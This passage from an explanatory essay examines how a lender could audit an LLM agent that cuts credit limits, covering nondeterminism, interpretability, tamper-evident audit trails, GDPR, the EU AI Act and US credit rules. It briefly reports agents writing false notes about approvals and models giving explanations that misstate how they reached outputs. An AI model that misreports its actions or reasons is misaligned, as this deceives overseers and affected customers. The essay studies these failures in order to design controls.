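The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains how this affects LLMs. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch determines how the software groups the additions. The token probabilities for one user's request therefore shift slightly with how many other people are using the server. If two tokens are nearly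 tied, the shift can change which one is the most probable.

A large Qwen model given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the relevant parts of the software so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of the new software took 42 seconds to do work that took the original software 26 seconds. The researchers had not put much effort into making it faster.

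A single token can change what a script does. After `len(`, the lender's model could write `approvals` or `set(approvals)`, and only the second obeys the rule on two employees. In an agent, a different token can also change a command, its result and every later step. Even if the arithmetic is perfectly repeatable, a rerun of the agent may give different results because the tickets and databases it reads have changed since the first run.

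The model may also have changed since it produced the output. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) note in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that vendors may keep patching and retraining a model after a customer has deployed it. Even if the name of the service stays the same, the model the lender tests in November might differ from the one that acted in September. A lender can keep the exact model file and use repeatable arithmetic if it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, but it depends on the provider for both if it rents one.

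An auditor who can't repeat a run exactly can still run the request many times. Suppose the model cuts the limit in 160 of 200 runs when Maria Lopez's file shows two missed payments, and in 60 of 200 when it shows one. The second missed payment then raises the probability of a cut from about 30% to about 80%. This is useful evidence of how the model treats customers like her, but it can't establish what determined the result of the run that set her limit. An exact repeat would confirm the record of that run, but it wouldn't explain the result either.

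### What interpretability research can show

Interpretability researchers look for causes inside the network. They record its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and search for patterns that accompany a particular concept. They then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the output changes. If suppressing a pattern linked to missed payments stopped the model from cutting a credit limit, that would be causal evidence, which a written explanation can't provide.

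In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, its answer described the school method of carrying the one.

This kind of evidence can support or refute a specific claim about a specific output, but it can't yet rule out other causes. To certify that a customer's nationality didn't influence her limit, an auditor would have to exclude every route by which that information could reach the output, including patterns nobody has identified. If suppressing one known pattern doesn't change the output, the information may still have reached it by another route, and the network may contain a second route that takes over when the first is blocked.

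The lender also can't do such work on a closed model, because it requires access to the network's internals. Davies and Bearman assume that no other method yet gives as much insight as written reasoning. In its overview of Astra, OpenAI calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought, which suggests that it considers the existing ones insufficient.

### A useful audit record

A good record can settle many questions even though nobody can fully explain the model. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail, a chronological log that combines technical events with human decisions, such as who approved a release and on what conditions. For each tool call, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing agents' actions, lists the selected tool, the format of its inputs, their values, the result and whatever later used that result. Adapted to the lender,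 the record might look like this:

| Field | What the lender stores | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Provider and exact release | Which model acted? |
| Prompt and settings | Standing instructions, request, temperature, available tools | What was the agent supposed to do, and what could it do? |
| Context | The full text of every query, including condensed history | Was the rule on approvals still there? |
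| Tool calls | Each tool, its inputs and the time | What did the agent try to do? |
| Results | What each tool returned, and the limits before and after | What happened, and what information did the agent have? |
| Approvals | Who approved which cut or release, when and on what conditions | Who allowed it? |

For the three hundred cuts with one approval each, the stored context shows whether the rule was still present at each cut, and the stored results show whether the tickets were clear. If the rule was present and every ticket plainly listed one approver, the record rules out a missing rule and bad data. It still doesn't establish why the model issued the command instead of stopping. The model's reasoning may contain a miscount or a decision to go ahead, but that evidence has all the weaknesses already described.

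Someone also has to be able to trust the record. In Ojewale and colleagues' design, each entry contains a hash computed from its own contents and the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If anyone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches, which reveals the change. This doesn't help if the original entry was false or was never made. A person who controls the whole log could also recompute every hash after the change, so Ojewale and colleagues suggest using digital signatures or depositing hashes with an outside service. At the lender, the surrounding software should write the entries, since agents have written false notes about approvals.

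Full records of context contain customers' data. Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping hashes and redacted summaries in the main log and storing the complete text under stricter access controls. The lender must still keep the complete text, because a hash can confirm that a document is the original but can't be used to reconstruct it.

In one of their examples, which closely resembles the lender's case, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's own underwriters later consider unsuitable for the customer. The audit trail shows which model version was live, what settings it had and who authorised it, but the bank still has to analyse logs and interview staff to find out why the customer got that advice. Ojewale and colleagues state that the trail establishes the order of events, but not that one event caused another.

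### The objection that people are opaque too

A loan officer's brain is no easier to read than a neural network, and people also give reasons that didn't drive their choices. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the rightmost pair. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position. Anthropic's hint experiments had a similar result.

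The objection is a good argument against banning models from decisions until their workings are fully transparent, since no employee could meet that standard. Models are easier to study than employees in one respect. An auditor can give the same model two files that differ only in nationality, hundreds of times, and it won't remember the earlier ones, whereas a loan officer would notice the pattern. This works only if the lender still has access to the version that made the decisions.

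But institutions have safeguards for when they can't see how people reach decisions. The lender requires two employees to approve each cut because it can't verify one employee's motives. It can also question an employee later, compare the answers with what colleagues remember, and discipline or dismiss someone who lied. A model has no memory of the decision beyond what the software has stored, so asking it later produces a new explanation from the record, and the model faces no penalty if that explanation is false. A single model can also apply the same bias to every customer on the same day, whereas loan officers' biases differ.

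The difficulty of auditing human reasoning is therefore a reason to put models under controls at least as strict as those for staff, including separate approvals and records that the decision-maker can't edit. Sometimes ordinary code is a better comparison than an employee. If a few lines of code could set a credit limit, the lender can use that code, which is easier to audit than either the model or a loan officer.

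## What explanations does the law require, and can these systems supply them?

Maria Lopez's right to an answer depends on where she lives and how the lender made the decision. Suppose the lender has customers in both the EU and the US. As before, the agent either sets each limit itself or writes a script that sets them, but this time employees have reviewed the script. The laws that apply mostly require a company to give reasons, keep records, or take responsibility for the result. None of the laws discussed here requires an explanation of a network's parameters.

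### Explanations under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

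The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The company told her that it had given equal weight to certain data about her. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the score it gave her even suggested very good credit standing.

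The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a company can't comply just by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. The company must give an explanation even if the system is complex. The judges suggested that a national court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

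If the reviewed script cut Maria Lopez's limit, the lender can provide that explanation: "You missed two payments. With one missed payment, your limit would have stayed at 5,000." Anyone with the code can confirm it. The GDPR still applies, because Article 22 covers any automated processing, with or without AI, and the employees who reviewed the code did not consider her case.

If the agent set the limit directly, the lender could send her the same two sentences, but they might not describe what the agent did. The lender could instead rerun the decision with altered files, as in the earlier example, where a second missed payment raised the chance of a cut from 30% to 80%. It could then accurately tell her that the second missed payment made a cut much more likely. The court didn't address whether explaining a change in probability is enough.

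The lender could avoid that uncertainty by running the model, say, 200 times on each file and cutting the limit only if most runs favour a cut. With those percentages, two missed payments would almost certainly produce a cut and one would not, so the two-sentence explanation would be true of the procedure the lender used. The repeated runs are expensive, and the explanation still identifies only one change that would have helped the customer. It does not rule out an improper influence, such as her nationality.

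A lender that uses a closed model may also lack the information it needs. Under the judgment, a company that claims a trade secret has to give the protected information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied customers access whenever access would reveal a trade secret. The lender therefore can't refuse disclosure just by calling the model secret, but it also can't hand over a record that only the model's provider holds. It would have to secure access to such records in its contract with the provider.

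Requiring two employees to approve each cut might take the decision outside Article 22, which covers only decisions made solely by automated means, but the employees would have to make a real decision. Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, a law firm's commentary, cites the court's 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, under which a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make or end a contract. By the same reasoning, Article 22 would probably still apply to the lender if the employees approved whatever number the agent proposed.

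### The AI Act and high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, and AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruiting, marking exams and assessing a person's creditworthiness. The creditworthiness entry excludes AI used to detect financial fraud.

These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the EU published an amending regulation on 24 July 2026, nine days before most of them were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by those dates are largely exempt until their design changes significantly.

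If the agent decides each limit, it assesses creditworthiness, so the lender should expect the Annex III duties to apply from December 2027:

| Article | Duty | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically throughout its life | A log of each decision, kept for at least six months |
| 13 | Those who use the system receive instructions on its capabilities and limits and on interpreting its output | Known error rates, and the kinds of file on which the agent does badly |
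| 14 | People can oversee the system, override it and stop it | Employees with the time and authority to reject a proposed limit |
| 86 | A person adversely affected by a decision can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | A letter to Maria Lopez |

The Act places most design duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed, and lighter duties on the deployer, which uses it. A lender that adapts a general-purpose agent to judge creditworthiness can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. It then can't leave the logging and instructions to the company that trained the model.

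Article 86 overlaps with the GDPR and applies only where EU law doesn't already give the person a right to an explanation. It could help when an employee makes the final decision with the agent's advice, because the decision doesn't have to be solely automated. It requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, not a full causal history of the output. The article is in a different chapter from the other three duties but depends on the same high-risk classification, so it probably has little effect before December 2027.

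The reviewed script is probably not an AI system under the Act, which defines one partly by its capacity to infer how to produce outputs from its inputs. The script only executes fixed instructions. This is not certain, because the recital that excludes simple rule-based software refers to rules defined "solely by natural persons", and here a model drafted the rule. The better reading is that the definition concerns what the system does when it runs, regardless of who wrote it. If the script also uses a risk score from a machine-learning system, though, that scoring system may be high-risk, and Maria Lopez could ask what part the score played.

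Annex III does not list writing software as a high-risk use. The high-risk requirements therefore don't apply to an agent that writes a web page, a game or the lender's database query merely because its output is hard to explain. But if the generated code becomes part of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider of that system must meet the Act's requirements for it, including those on accuracy and cybersecurity, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

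Other laws can require controls on ordinary code. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and many other financial companies since January 2025, requires them to record, test, assess and approve changes to their software. If the act covers the lender, a script that goes from the agent to the live database without these steps is a compliance problem, even though the coding agent isn't high-risk.

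### Liability for harmful software

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act directly determines who pays when generated code causes an accident. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. A person who suffers harm has to show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

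Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to write an update for a smart heater, and the heater overheats and burns a customer's kitchen. If the customer sues and presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The court can also presume a defect or causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the customer has shown that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

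Opacity can therefore count against the manufacturer. The manufacturer doesn't have to explain why the model wrote the faulty line, because the court asks whether the heater was as safe as people are entitled to expect. Test records or a proof about the temperature control could help show there was no defect. Records of diligent work don't excuse an actual defect. The manufacturer may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but a well-known coding flaw would seldom qualify.

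The directive gives Maria Lopez no claim over the cut to her credit limit, whether the model or the script made it, because purely financial loss isn't covered. The directive covers injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that a person doesn't use professionally. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people prove claims based on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025, so national law still mainly governs these claims.

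The Cyber Resilience Act is meant to prevent insecure software and connected devices from being sold or otherwise supplied commercially in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of the remaining duties start on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to assess security risks, supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, take care when they include other people's components, and keep a list of the components in the software.

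These duties apply to generated code just as they do to code that people write. If a model invented a package name and an attacker registered it, the manufacturer would have to check that package like any other component, and the list would help it find affected products later. The lender's internal script is probably outside the Act, because the lender doesn't supply it to anyone. A phone app it supplies to customers is more likely to be covered.

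### Specific reasons under American credit law

In the United States, Maria Lopez's rights come from credit laws. According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026), the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require lenders that refuse credit or charge more for it to give notices that specifically and accurately explain the principal reasons. These laws predate language models, but they apply to machine-learning models as they do to any other method of making credit decisions.

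Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, extends the duty to many unfavourable changes to existing accounts. A lender must either state its reasons or tell the customer she can ask for them. Reasons such as "you did not meet our internal standards" or "your score was too low" are not specific enough.

An exception could apply to Maria Lopez. A lender doesn't have to send this notice when it acts on an account because the customer is currently behind on payments for that account. If she has caught up and the lender cuts her limit because of the past delinquency, it generally does have to send the notice. An agent that drafts notices would need to distinguish these cases, which is a good task for a fixed rule.

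With the script, the lender can give the reason as "two missed payments on this account". Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the borrower, so it does not have to justify a cut of a fifth instead of a tenth. Anti-discrimination rules still apply to the choice of factors.

When the agent decides directly, the difficulty is giving accurate reasons. The commentary requires the stated reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered, and it bars the lender from omitting a principal one. This is close to the CJEU's phrase "actually applied", though the two rules developed separately. If the agent cut the limit because a note mentioned a divorce and then wrote "missed payments", the notice would be false even if the borrower had missed two payments, and checking the payment record would not reveal the mistake.

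Lenders that use conventional machine learning have a related problem, since they often estimate each factor's influence with a separate explanation technique. FinRegLab describes how lenders check whether a technique is reliable in the setting where they use it. Such checks are harder for a language model that reads free text, because it lacks a conventional credit model's fixed list of inputs to vary, and a customer's file may contain any number of remarks that could influence the answer.

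### Guidance to American banks

Banks also answer to supervisors. In April 2026 three federal agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on managing models, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that banks test a model's design, compare its outputs with real outcomes, monitor it in use, and have independent experts challenge it. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Failing to follow it is not in itself a ground for supervisory criticism, but supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

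Neither version of the lender's system clearly falls under this guidance. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so the guidance does not cover the agent that decides. The definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so the guidance probably does not cover the script either. It would cover a conventional statistical model that produces the lender's risk scores. The Federal Reserve says a bank's own governance practices should determine the controls on anything the guidance leaves out.

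*Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced the same change for the national banks that the OCC supervises. It also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and a handbook on model risk. The agencies said they would soon ask banks for information about their use of AI, including agents.

In November, the OCC went further on its own with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which announced a framework for the examiners who assess banks' use of "super intelligence", the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence. The framework creates no new requirements. The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the framework covers, among other things, whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for the notices that credit law requires. The framework lists real-time credit decisions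 among its examples of the most critical uses and places AI-assisted underwriting one tier lower.

If the fictional lender were a national bank, letting the agent set limits would therefore attract the closest scrutiny. The script would not automatically be low-risk either, because even a short script can do a lot of damage if it has write access to every customer's limit. In one of the framework's examples, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts text.

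Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or if a supplier can change the model. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* mentions human approval for consequential decisions and records sufficient to reconstruct significant actions. An audit trail can supply the records.

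Human approval helps only if the reviewer can realistically object. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), reviewers may need the expertise, information and authority to reject an action, and high-volume approvals can undermine this safeguard. An employee who approves three hundred credit cuts in ten minutes spends an average of two seconds on each. The bank also remains accountable when it rents the model, or when a supplier's product contains another company's model that the bank doesn't know about.

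Supervisors were already asking such questions before the framework appeared. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the three agencies were asking banks whether they could track and audit agents' decisions and shut the agents down.

### Can controls make up for an opaque model?

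One position is that a system whose workings nobody can explain can't meet these duties. The concern has some official support. An OCC report from the spring, quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), lists "lack of explainability" and difficulties with validation among the challenges of advanced AI. The legal argument rests on the word "actually" in both European and American law. A model's explanation may be false even if the lender logs it securely, and an employee who approves the cut after reading it knows no more about the reason than the customer does.

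This argument is strong when one sampled output both sets the limit and gives the reason for it, but much weaker against the reviewed script, which Maria Lopez's lawyer can read without looking inside the model.

The opposing position is that the law regulates the lender's conduct, and that controls around the model can make this conduct explainable. Several of the rules allow this reading. The CJEU accepted that information about alternative outcomes might be enough. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools and methods available, which is much less than complete insight into the network. If employees decide each case themselves, the lender can report their reasons instead of explaining the model's output.

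Software can also check what the model tells customers. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system that helps assessors write reports on damaged medical devices. Before the LLM writes anything, the software uses fixed rules to check that the file contains enough information. One rule requires either the device's type, category and serial number, or its category with a description of the damage and the party involved. After the LLM writes the text, the software checks that dates and identifiers match the file exactly, and compares freer statements with the file by similarity of meaning.

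The system detected over 83% of hallucinations in structured details and 72% of invented statements, and assessors needed 30% less time per report. A lender shouldn't rely on this check alone before sending out letters, since it missed more than a quarter of the invented statements. The lender could check missed payments and dates more reliably by looking them up in its own database. But while the lender can confirm this way that Maria Lopez missed two payments, it can't confirm that they were the reason for the cut.

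Controls on the decision are more effective than controls on the letter. The lender could have the LLM extract a few facts from documents, such as whether a customer has lost her job, and have a fixed rule set the limit from those facts. The model could still misread a document, but the customer would see the fact the lender relied on and could correct it. The stated reason would be accurate as long as the rule used only those facts. An employee could also check those facts before approving a cut.

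The controls position is therefore convincing on records, oversight and responsibility in both versions, and on reasons when the decision follows a readable rule. When the agent sets limits directly, the lender would have to rely on repeated tests, and no ruling discussed here has accepted or rejected such tests as an explanation. Using a script avoids that legal risk. Where no script can make the decision, it is safer for an employee to read the file and give their own reasons.
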